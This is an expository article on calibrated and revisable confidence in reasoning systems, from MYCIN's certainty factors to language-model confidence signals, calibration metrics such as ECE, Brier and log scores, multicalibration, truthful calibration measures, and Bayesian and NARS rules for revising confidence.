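# Calibrated and Revisable Confidence in Reasoning Systems

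## What it means for a machine's confidence to be calibrated, revisable and in line with human expectations

A reasoning system is software that draws conclusions from information, using either explicit rules or a trained model. Many such systems give a stated confidence, which is a number or phrase for how likely a conclusion is to be right, such as "80%" or "strongly suggestive evidence". This confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. It is revisable when it changes by the right amount as evidence comes in. Whether it is in line with human expectations is harder to say, because people use that phrase to mean at least three different things.

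### Two systems and their numbers

Stanford University researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on which organism was the likely cause of a severe bacterial infection and which antibiotics to give. The physician typed in facts about the patient and the laboratory cultures, and the program applied if-then rules to them, 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives several of these rules in English. Under Rule 37, if an organism of uncertain identity is gram-negative in the standard staining test, rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. The .8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that sets the strength of the inference.

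MYCIN's designers recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that the specialists who supplied the rules kept using expressions like "suggests" and "lends credence to", so the team attached such numbers to the rules to show each conclusion's degree of certainty. The designers first meant the numbers as probabilities but later gave up a purely probabilistic reading. The .8 in rule 37 therefore does not simply mean "in eight such cases out of ten", though a reader could easily take it that way.

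A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, has no list of rules to consult. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of an obscure question someone might ask one, which is on which American television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first appeared. The model can name a station in a fluent sentence whether or not its training text established the answer.

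A language model's confidence can show in several places. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) starts with the probabilities that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Multiplying them together gives a probability for the whole answer. The model can also write out a figure, such as "I am 80% sure", when a user asks for one. Its wording also carries hedges, doubts and refusals, which users interpret whether or not anyone designed them as signals. The internal probabilities, which most users don't see, may be well calibrated while the written figure is not, or the reverse.

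### What stated confidence is for

One use of a confidence figure is to help readers decide how much to check an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and one wanted a confidence figure as a guide to "how much research I should put in myself". A reader could rely on the answer if the figure was high and consult other sources if it was low.

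Software can also act on a confidence score without a person reading it first. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) sets out a simple rule in which the model answers alone when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise hands the question to a human. *Know Your Limits* (2024) describes abstention as refusing to answer when uncertain. Abstention needs a similar cut-off but leaves the user without a substitute answer. For agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat confidence as the signal for whether to act, ask the user or stop. Yona and colleagues add decisions about when to search and how far to trust the results.

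A confidence score alone does not show how a system should respond. Confidence can be low because the question is ambiguous or has several valid answers, or because the system lacks knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the problem lies in the question and retrieving more information when the problem is missing knowledge. This distinction is sound, because a search cannot resolve a question with two meanings. But when a question is ambiguous and a user is present, asking what they meant seems better than abstaining.

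### A hundred answers at 80%

Suppose a program answers 100 questions, states 80% confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points, the amount by which its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. If it had got 90 right, it would have been underconfident by 10 points.

Overconfidence can be expensive. If a wrong answer costs a hospital four times as much as a call to a specialist who always knows the answer, letting the program answer alone is cheaper on average whenever its chance of error is below one in four. The hospital therefore sets the confidence threshold at 75%. All 100 of the program's answers clear the threshold, but 40 are wrong. Those errors cost as much as 160 calls, whereas sending every question to the specialist would have cost 100 calls.

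A single answer given with 80% confidence can't show that a program is miscalibrated, because some answers at that confidence should be wrong. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so judging it takes a fair number of them. If a perfectly calibrated program gives ten independent answers at 80% confidence, it will get six or fewer right about one time in eight by chance. With 100 such answers, it would almost never get 60 or fewer right.

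If a system reports 80% confidence in every answer but is right 60% of the time, lowering every 80% to 60% makes it perfectly calibrated. Adjusting confidences afterwards with a correction learned from past answers is called recalibration. Here it gives the user almost no help in telling which answers are right, because every answer still has the same confidence. Yona and colleagues use a constant confidence of 60% as an example of calibration without discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

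A second program also gets 60 of 100 answers right, but it gives 90% confidence to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other fifty, of which 15 are right. It too is perfectly calibrated, and the user knows which half to check. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A program that gives every answer 60% scores 0.5, no better than chance, while the program with two levels scores about 0.81.

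A system's confidence scores can discriminate perfectly between its right and wrong answers and still be badly calibrated. If a program gave 99% to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones, the scores would separate the two, but anyone who took the 95% at face value would trust answers that were always wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) says that poor calibration leads the user to misinterpret the score, while zero discrimination makes the score uninformative.

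### What new evidence should do

The program that gives every answer 80% confidence now checks one of its hundred answers, the name of the television station, by looking up the series in an archive. The archive confirms 90% of right answers, but because some of its entries are muddled, it also confirms 30% of wrong ones.

Counting cases shows how much the confidence should change. Among 100 answers with a calibrated confidence of 80%, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The archive confirms 72 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, so a confirmation should raise the confidence to about 92%. It contradicts the other 8 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so a contradiction should lower the confidence to about 36%. The fall is larger than the rise because a contradiction is seven times as common for wrong answers as for right ones, while a confirmation is only three times as common for right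 answers as for wrong ones. If the archive confirmed every answer, a confirmation should not change the confidence.

This change is called revision. It responds to new evidence about one answer, whereas recalibration applies a correction based on the system's past record.

A system can revise its confidence correctly and still be badly calibrated if its starting confidence was wrong. The program gave 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, but only 60 were right. The archive would confirm 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so a confirmed answer is right about 82% of the time. Updating correctly from 80%, the program would report 92%. Calibration and revision therefore need separate tests.

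Revisable confidence must also stay the same when the program receives no relevant new information. If a user objects to a claim about Canadian television, repeating the objection more loudly should not change the program's confidence, but saying they watched the first broadcast should, because that is evidence, whatever its quality.

How far a system's confidence should move when new evidence arrives depends on how much evidence already supports it, which is called the weight of evidence. For example, two programs might estimate the probability of an outcome by counting similar past cases. If one has seen the outcome in four of five cases and the other in 800 of 1,000, both report 80%, and a user cannot tell from that figure that the first estimate is much more fragile. One further case without the outcome lowers the first estimate to 67% but the second only to 79.9%.

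MYCIN's certainty factors had a related defect, which its designers acknowledge in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the findings raised the probability of a conclusion by a fairly precise 20%, or that the rule's writer felt there was some positive connection but was only 20% certain of it. The program had no second number to record the difference.

### Three senses of matching human expectations

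Being "in line with human expectations" sometimes means that a system gives the confidence an expert would give. MYCIN's team wanted something close to this. They aimed for good decisions, comparable to those of experts, that both specialists and practising physicians could follow, but they did not try to copy how specialists think. Matching experts is a reasonable goal when nobody can establish the right answer quickly, but the system also picks up the experts' faults. If specialists are 80% confident and right 60% of the time, a program that matches them exactly is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

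Confidence can also be in line with human expectations in the sense that people understand it as intended. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used and interpreted "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Numbers can be ambiguous too, since listeners tend to take round ones as approximate and people disagree about what a percentage measures. Some of the users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the response that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence as a sign that the system had already checked. These interpretations lead to different behaviour. Someone who thinks 80% means that four-fifths of the text is accurate will look for a wrong sentence in every answer, when the actual risk is that one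 answer in five is entirely wrong.

The intended meaning of expressed confidence also varies. Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. That is useful to know, but a model can repeat an error every time, so a user who takes the phrase to mean "this is probably true" has misunderstood it.

Finally, a machine is in line with human expectations when it is right as often as its users expect. These expectations can come from anywhere, including the tone of an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) give a made-up example in which a model's internal confidence in its answer is 0.46, but a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95. They measure the human-model calibration gap, which is the difference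 between how well the model's confidence is calibrated and how well people's confidence in the model is calibrated. People also form expectations from a model's earlier answers, so a model can disappoint them without stating any confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study how people who have seen a model succeed or fail on one question judge where else it will succeed.

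A case adapted from MYCIN shows that a program's confidence can match an expert's without being calibrated or correctly understood by its users. Several organisms can infect a burned patient, but MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program prints 0.8 for *Pseudomonas* and that the organism turns up in 40 of every 100 such patients. The specialist who helped write the rule would also have given 0.8, meaning "do not leave this untreated". A physician on the ward misreads the number as a probability and expects 80 infections per 100 patients instead of 40.

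Printing "40% probability" with a line of explanation would fix both failures, but the system would no longer agree with the specialist. It might also lead a hurried reader to withhold a drug that the patient needs. A better design would probably report the probability and the danger separately.

A calibrated confidence value may be awkward to use even when everyone understands it. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) adds to ordinary calibration the requirement that a system's confidence suitably fit the decision maker's confidence in their own judgement.

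### Which studies can answer which questions

Mathematical results can establish what a given score rewards and how confidence should change when the reliability of the evidence is known. They hold for any system that meets their assumptions, so they cannot show whether a particular program behaves well. Evaluations of early expert systems such as MYCIN, which encode specialists' rules, test whether numbers tuned to specialists' judgement lead to decisions that other specialists accept.

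Researchers usually evaluate language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark can measure calibration and discrimination over thousands of answers, but it does not test whether readers understand those answers correctly. In training experiments, researchers alter a model and compare it with the unaltered version to identify what caused an improvement. In other experiments, they give a system evidence, or pressure it without evidence, and record how much its confidence changes.

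Researchers need experiments with human participants to learn how people understand a stated confidence and whether they then rely on the right answers. Studies that use human judgement as the target measure agreement, which is informative where no answer key exists but risky where the humans are wrong. Records of systems in use, such as those in weather forecasting and medicine, can be checked against real outcomes. But researchers can't choose the cases, and it is often hard to tell how much of a good or bad record is due to the system rather than the people working with it.

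## Mathematical results on measuring calibration

Suppose a program answers 100 law questions and 100 arithmetic questions and gives 80% confidence in every answer. It gets 60 of the law questions and all of the arithmetic questions right. Over the 200 answers it is right 80% of the time, so by the usual definition it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is 20 percentage points too high in law and 20 points too low in arithmetic. Only some formulas for measuring calibration give this program a perfect score.

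### The formulas

In what follows, p is the confidence in one answer, from 0 to 1, y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and N is the number of answers. The simplest measure is signed overconfidence, which ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, call the calibration gap:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ (p − y)

The program scores +0.2 in law and −0.2 in arithmetic, and the two cancel to 0 overall.

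Expected calibration error (ECE) stops gaps at different confidence levels from cancelling. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence. If bin k holds nₖ answers with average confidence cₖ, and a share aₖ of them are right, then

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |cₖ − aₖ|

All 200 answers land in one bin, with average confidence 0.8 and 80% right, so the ECE is 0 as well.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, points below it are overconfident, and points above it are underconfident. The program's single point lies on the diagonal. If the evaluator plots the subjects separately, the law point drops to 0.6 and the arithmetic point rises to 1.0. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace these diagrams to tables that meteorologists compiled around 1920.

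The Brier score and the log score judge each answer before averaging, and lower is better for both:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

log score = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

At 80% confidence, a right answer adds 0.04 to the Brier sum and a wrong one adds 0.64, so 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones give an average Brier score of 0.16. The Brier and log scores differ most at the extremes of confidence. A wrong answer at 100% confidence adds 1 to the Brier sum but makes the log score infinite.

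Written as a formula, AUROC is

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Every pair ties here, so the program scores 0.5.

Now suppose the program's developers move its two confidences apart in steps, without changing its answers, until it gives 0.6 in law and 1.0 in arithmetic. The table groups answers by their exact confidence.

| Confidence in law / arithmetic | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
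|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.79 / 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.156 | 0.488 | 0.81 |
| 0.70 / 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.400 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 / 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.337 | 0.81 |

The Brier and log scores improve at every step. ECE rises from 0 to 0.19 and then falls back to 0, so a developer who tracked only ECE would undo the first step. AUROC reaches 0.81 immediately and stays there because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

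### Why the Brier score is proper

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the program reports p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, only when p = q.

Squaring the distance between p and y is essential. If an evaluator averaged the unsquared distance, reporting 0.6 on the law questions would score 0.48 and reporting 1.0 would score 0.40, so the overconfident program would get the better, lower score.

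*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) distinguishes proper rules from strictly proper ones, under which only the true probability gets the best score. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper. Misclassification error, which counts how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of one half, is proper but not strictly proper, since 0.6 and 0.99 score the same on the law questions. ECE is not proper. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats the standard criticism that trivial forecasts can minimise it, and the flat 0.8 is such a forecast.

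### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. For forecasts that take a limited set of values pₖ, with a the overall share of right answers,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels are from the overall success rate, and higher is better.

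Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in every row of the table. The flat 0.8 has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its score is also 0.16. Giving 0.6 and 1.0 keeps reliability at 0 but raises resolution to 0.04, because each subject's success rate is 0.2 from the average, and the score falls to 0.12. Giving 0.7 and 0.9 has the same resolution but a reliability of 0.01, so the score is 0.13. The last row therefore scores better than the first only because of its higher resolution, which ECE does not measure.

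Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the three terms by comparing forecasts. Reliability is how much the Brier score falls when each stated value is replaced by the success rate observed at that value. Resolution is how much lower those corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the overall success rate, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's own score. Recalibration leaves the flat program's resolution at 0, because a correction based only on the stated 0.8 gives law and arithmetic the same new value. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to every strictly proper score, including the log score.

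Real measurements show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of obtaining a confidence on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. The models' written confidence had a lower ECE than the rate of agreement among ten sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068), but the agreement rate had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The written confidence had a low ECE because it clustered near the overall success rate, and in nine of the ten test conditions it never rose above 50%. The agreement rate would therefore be more useful for deciding which answers to check, despite its higher ECE.

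Comparing Brier scores between systems requires care because each system is scored on whether its own answers are right, so the uncertainty term depends on its accuracy. Two weather forecasters, by contrast, predict the same rain. A program that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 confidence scores 0.0475. This is much better than 0.12, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

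ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, and report that the most accurate of their 15 language models was not the best calibrated. That comparison is weak, because the two leading models both scored 0.103 and the score mixes calibration with accuracy and resolution. A sturdier result is that five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence.

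### Bins and small samples

The second row of the table, 0.79 in law and 0.81 in arithmetic, shows how much the ECE can depend on the choice of bins. Ten bins of equal width have a boundary at 0.8, which separates the subjects and gives an ECE of 0.19. Twelve bins have boundaries at 0.75 and 0.83, so all 200 answers share a bin and the ECE is 0. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case, in which the forecast is slightly above one half for an outcome that is certain to happen and slightly below one half for an outcome that is certain not to. The binned ECE is 0 with an odd number of bins and about one half with an even number.

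Language models are prone to this problem because they tend to report confidence in a few round figures. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and found a relative difference of about 13% between using 10 and 20 bins. The model's confidence scores clustered at 90, 95 and 100.

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared bins of equal width with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Switching to the second kind raised the ECE of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156, but barely changed that of Jev, a model whose confidences spread almost continuously (0.157 to 0.154). The paper describes the models' ranking as stable, but on these figures Sonnet 5 goes from much better than Jev to very slightly worse. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu,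 Wu and colleagues (2025) found a clearer reversal in the ranking of image classifiers when they changed the number of bins between 5 and 2,000.

Even with sensible bins, ECE is usually too high in small samples. Suppose the program is perfectly calibrated and gives 0.6 in law and 1.0 in arithmetic. In a test of 100 questions per subject, it will rarely get exactly 60 law questions right. It might get 55 or 65, and ECE counts either as an error because it takes the absolute value. The average ECE over many such tests is about 0.02, rising to about 0.06 with ten questions per subject.

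Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time, and found that expected calibration error (ECE) was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE can hide real differences among the best systems. Wide bins can also make the estimate too low, because opposite errors cancel within a bin. Using bins with equal numbers of answers reduced the bias. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived upper bounds on the bias and used them to derive an optimal number of bins.

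In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate miscalibration without bins. They build on the idea behind Siegert's derivation, that miscalibration is the improvement available from recalibrating. They fit a correction on some of the answers and measure the improvement on the rest. Since the fitted correction may not be the best one, the result is on average no higher than the true error. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in a very simple setting. A low V-ECE therefore doesn't establish that a system is well calibrated, but a high one is hard to attribute to binning.

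### What smoothing changes

ECE jumps because it treats 0.79 and 0.81 as unrelated numbers. Smooth calibration error ties nearby confidences together:

smooth calibration error = the maximum, over permitted weights w, of the average of w(p)(y − p)

The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the weights for two confidences can differ by no more than the confidences do. Without the second restriction, the formula would give the ECE, since the weight could be +1 wherever the program is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident. In the second row of the table, the weights for 0.79 and 0.81 can differ by only 0.02, so the smooth error is 0.0019, while the ECE is 0.19.

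Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring miscalibration as the average distance the confidences would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. The tiny figure makes sense by this measure, because moving the confidences by 0.01 returns both subjects to 0.8, where they are perfectly calibrated. The researchers prove that smooth calibration error tracks this distance about as well as is possible using only confidences and outcomes.

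Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE applies a similar idea to the reliability diagram. It replaces the bins with a weighted average in which nearby confidences count most, and automatically sets the width of that average in proportion to the measured error. Their software plots the resulting curve, so a reader can see which confidences are miscalibrated.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) states that smooth calibration error can be negative and so distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. This looks like a mistake, because the error is a maximum over allowed weightings, and setting every weight to zero is allowed, so it can't fall below zero. Signed overconfidence is a simpler way to distinguish the two.

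Smoothing has a drawback for people who act on a threshold. If a forecast is perfectly calibrated, no relabelling of its values can improve the expected result under any proper score. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that a small smooth error does not guarantee this. For example, a program might give 0.49 to each of its right answers and 0.51 to an equal number of wrong ones. Its smooth error is only about 0.005, but a user who accepts everything above 0.5 accepts only wrong answers. Adding a little random noise to the confidence before deciding restores a weaker guarantee. Still, the sharp error that smoothing removes may be the error that matters to a hospital with a fixed cut-off.

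### Calibration within groups

These measures reveal the fault in the flat 0.8 only if someone splits the answers by subject. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, turned such splitting into a formal requirement they named multicalibration. An evaluator lists the groups, which may overlap. For every group and every confidence value v, the success rate among group members that received v must be within a tolerance α of v, apart from a small fraction of cases. If the list includes law and arithmetic, the flat 0.8 fails because it differs from the success rate by 0.2 in both.

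Their algorithm looks for a group and a confidence value where the confidence differs from the observed rate of correct answers, shifts those confidences towards that rate, and repeats. Law questions make up half the answers, so correcting their confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the overall Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Correcting arithmetic lowers it by another 0.02. Every sufficiently large correction lowers the score, and the score can't go below zero, so the process must stop.

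This argument also shows why multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can start from any predictor and reach a multicalibrated one that is no less accurate. In a simple version of their bound, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of 1/α, where α is the tolerance. It grows at the same rate as the smallest group shrinks, so halving either the tolerance or the size of that group multiplies the bound by 64.

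Calibration is also hard to measure for small groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that the usual measure multiplies a group's error by its share of the answers, so a group with 2% of the answers and confidence off by 0.5 contributes only 0.01. The paper therefore also reports the worst group's unweighted error. But this brings back the small-sample problem, because confidence on ten law questions can look miscalibrated by 0.12 by chance.

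Multicalibration still requires someone to choose the groups. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that it can overlook any group left off the list, and proposes finding more groups in the patterns the predictor has learned. Protecting every possible group is not feasible because, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues observe, it would essentially require perfect predictions, and once the outcomes are known, anyone can assemble a group that did better than forecast, perhaps only by luck.

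Suppose the 100 law questions consist of 50 on contracts, of which the program gets 45 right, and 50 on criminal law, of which it gets 15 right. One version of the program assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every law question, and another assigns 0.9 to those on contracts and 0.3 to those on criminal law. Both versions are perfectly calibrated on law and on arithmetic, even though they assign different confidence to the same contract question.

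A single question belongs to many classes with different success rates, and its probability seems to depend on which class one picks. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The finer division gets a better Brier score here, but one can go on dividing, into contracts about land, then contracts about land in Scotland, until each class holds one question and has a success rate of 0 or 1. Narrower classes are more relevant to the question but contain fewer cases. Multicalibration keeps confidence calibrated on every listed class at once, which is a gain, but it doesn't determine the right confidence for a single question.

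### Which measures can be gamed

The contract and criminal law questions also show how a forecaster can cheat by giving every answer the same confidence. Suppose the true chances of success are 0.9 in contracts, 0.3 in criminal law and 1.0 in arithmetic. In a fresh test of the same size, a program that reports these chances has an expected ECE of about 0.021. A program that reports 0.8 for every answer has a lower expected ECE, about 0.015, because the random errors in different subjects partly cancel when all the answers share a bin.

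Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gains little or nothing by reporting anything else. They also want a calibrated forecaster's average error to approach zero as data accumulates, and a miscalibrated forecaster's average error not to. ECE and smooth calibration error meet both of these conditions but are not truthful. Proper scores are truthful, but a calibrated forecaster's average score does not approach zero. For example, the program that correctly gives 0.6 and 1.0 keeps a Brier score of about 0.12 however many questions it answers.

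Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that the cheat of replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises ECE, smooth calibration error or the other measures they examine, whatever the outcomes. They then construct a measure that meets all three conditions for forecasts judged as a batch. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a random boundary, sums p − y within each bin, adds the squares of the two sums and divides by N². The final figure is the average over all boundaries.

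The proof resembles the one for the Brier score. The expected error is the sum of a term that is zero for honest forecasts and a term that depends only on how unpredictable the outcomes are. Dividing by N² shrinks the second term as the number of answers grows. But a truthful measure only guarantees that dishonest forecasts can't lower the expected error. In the original example, the flat 0.8 and the pair 0.6 and 1.0 both score 0, so the evaluator still needs the Brier score to tell them apart.

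A proper scoring rule can reward wrong answers when a system chooses which answer to give. If a program's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, reporting 50% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score of 0. Lu and colleagues identify a related weakness in calibration errors that consider only a system's top answer, and fix it by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. If the chosen answer has probability q of being right, the penalty changes the expected score from q(1 − q) to 1 − q², which always falls as q rises. The problem matters most when developers use such a score as a training reward.

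When forecasts come one after another, a forecaster can also make up for an unlucky start by misreporting easy cases later. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure can meet all three conditions exactly in that setting, although the advantage from misreporting can be made extremely small. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) reports that the approximately truthful measure from Haghtalab and colleagues can't guarantee good results for everyone who acts on the forecasts.

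### From proofs to real systems

These theorems treat the questions as fixed. If the program's users ask 90 law questions for every 10 in arithmetic, it will be right 64% of the time, and the ECE of giving a flat 0.8 will rise from 0 in testing to 0.16. Giving 0.6 for law and 1.0 for arithmetic would stay calibrated under that change. It would not stay calibrated if users asked about another country's law, where the program might be right 40% of the time, and no proof can show in advance that this will happen.

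Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster that has a probability for an event gets its best expected score by reporting that probability. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's "95%" comes from anything like a probability, since it might instead reflect how often people write "95%" in the training text.

The formulas also assume that y is correct. If the answer key is wrong on five of the 100 arithmetic questions, a program that answered all of them correctly will appear to be 95% accurate. Its justified confidence of 1.0 will look overconfident, and its log score will be infinite.

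Evaluators differ in how they handle answers that come with no usable confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) leaves them out of its confidence measures. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal or an unreadable reply as a random guess at 25%, because leaving it out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are.

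## Formal rules for revising confidence as evidence arrives

Calibration scores compare confidence with known outcomes. Before an outcome is known, a reasoning system should revise its confidence as new evidence arrives. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an answer are its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, so 80% confidence means odds of 4 to 1.

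new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the answer is right / chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For the archive that confirms 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a confirmation has a ratio of 90/30, or 3. It raises the odds from 4 to 12, which is a probability of 12/13, or 92%, the same result as counting cases. If a second archive of the same quality also confirms the answer, and the two archives make mistakes independently, the odds triple again to 36 and the confidence reaches 97%.

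### Whether one number is enough

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood ratio, but sources often supply only a probability. In *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, first published in 1993, Wang (2013) argues that a single probability cannot guide its own revision, because it doesn't show how much evidence it rests on or whether that evidence overlaps with another source's. Suppose one body of evidence gives a claim 80% and another gives it 50%. If the 80% comes from thousands of cases and the 50% from a handful, the combined figure should stay near 80%. If the cases behind the 50% are already among those behind the 80%, it should stay at exactly 80%.

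Wang adds that Bayes' rule accepts new evidence only if it is a definite fact to which the system has already assigned a nonzero probability. A designer can build a survey result such as "about 90% of doves fly" into the starting probabilities, but the system can't learn such a result later through Bayes' rule. Jeffrey's rule, an extension of Bayes' rule, accepts evidence of the form "the probability of A is now 70%", but the new figure completely replaces the old one, no matter how much evidence supported the old one.

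Bayesians reply that the 80% is only a summary. A system can hold a probability distribution over an unknown success rate, and the spread of the distribution reflects how much evidence the system has. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose density at a rate x is proportional to x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Beta(4, 1) and Beta(800, 200) both have a mean of 80%, but one failure lowers the first mean to about 67% and the second to about 79.9%.

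Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher who defended this view in the 1980s, suggested using the standard deviation to show how far expectations might change. Wang objects that if a test gives the same result n times, the standard deviation of the results is zero for any n. But the relevant standard deviation is that of the probability distribution over the success rate, which is still uncertain. If all rates were equally likely at the start, this standard deviation is 0.24 after one success, 0.08 after ten and 0.01 after 100.

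Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, proposed measuring how much a belief would shift under different possible findings. Wang accepts the idea but correctly points out that it covers only findings the system can already represent. A Beta distribution does not specify how to revise a belief when new evidence involves a concept the system lacks, or shows that the past cases were of the wrong kind. The rest of Wang's argument applies to systems that store one number per claim, but not to Bayesian systems that store a distribution.

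### Frequency and confidence in NARS

Wang's alternative is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program meant to reason when knowledge, time and memory are all short. It attaches two numbers to each statement, which Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines from the amount of positive evidence w+ and the amount of all evidence w:

frequency f = w+/w

confidence c = w/(w + k)

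The constant k is an amount of evidence that the system might receive in the near future. One black crow and 10,000 black crows both give "crows are black" a frequency of 1, but with k = 1 the confidence is 0.5 after one crow and 0.9999 after 10,000. After k more units of evidence, the frequency must lie between w+/(w + k) and (w+ + k)/(w + k), a range whose width is 1 − c.

Revision in NARS adds up separate bodies of evidence. With k = 1, a statement that 8 of 10 cases support has f = 0.8 and c = 10/11. A second source has two other cases, one of which supports the statement, so its f is 0.5 and its c is 2/3. Together, 9 of 12 cases support the statement, which gives f = 0.75 and c = 12/13. NARS can compute this from the two (f, c) pairs alone, because w = kc/(1 − c) recovers the amounts of evidence, 10 and 2. Confidence depends only on the amount of evidence, so the result is higher than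 either source's confidence even though the sources disagree.

To choose between statements, NARS turns the pair into a single expectation, e. Putting in the definitions of f and c gives

e = c(f − ½) + ½ = (w+ − w/2)/(w + k) + ½ = (w+ + k/2)/(w + k)

For 9 cases in 12, this is 9.5/13, or 0.73. A Bayesian who starts from Beta(k/2, k/2) and sees the same cases ends with Beta(w+ + k/2, w − w+ + k/2), whose mean is the same number. With k = 2, the starting distribution treats all rates as equally likely. Wang acknowledges the resemblance but rejects the Bayesian reading because NARS doesn't assume that there is a true rate to estimate, though for plain counts both readings lead to the same bets.

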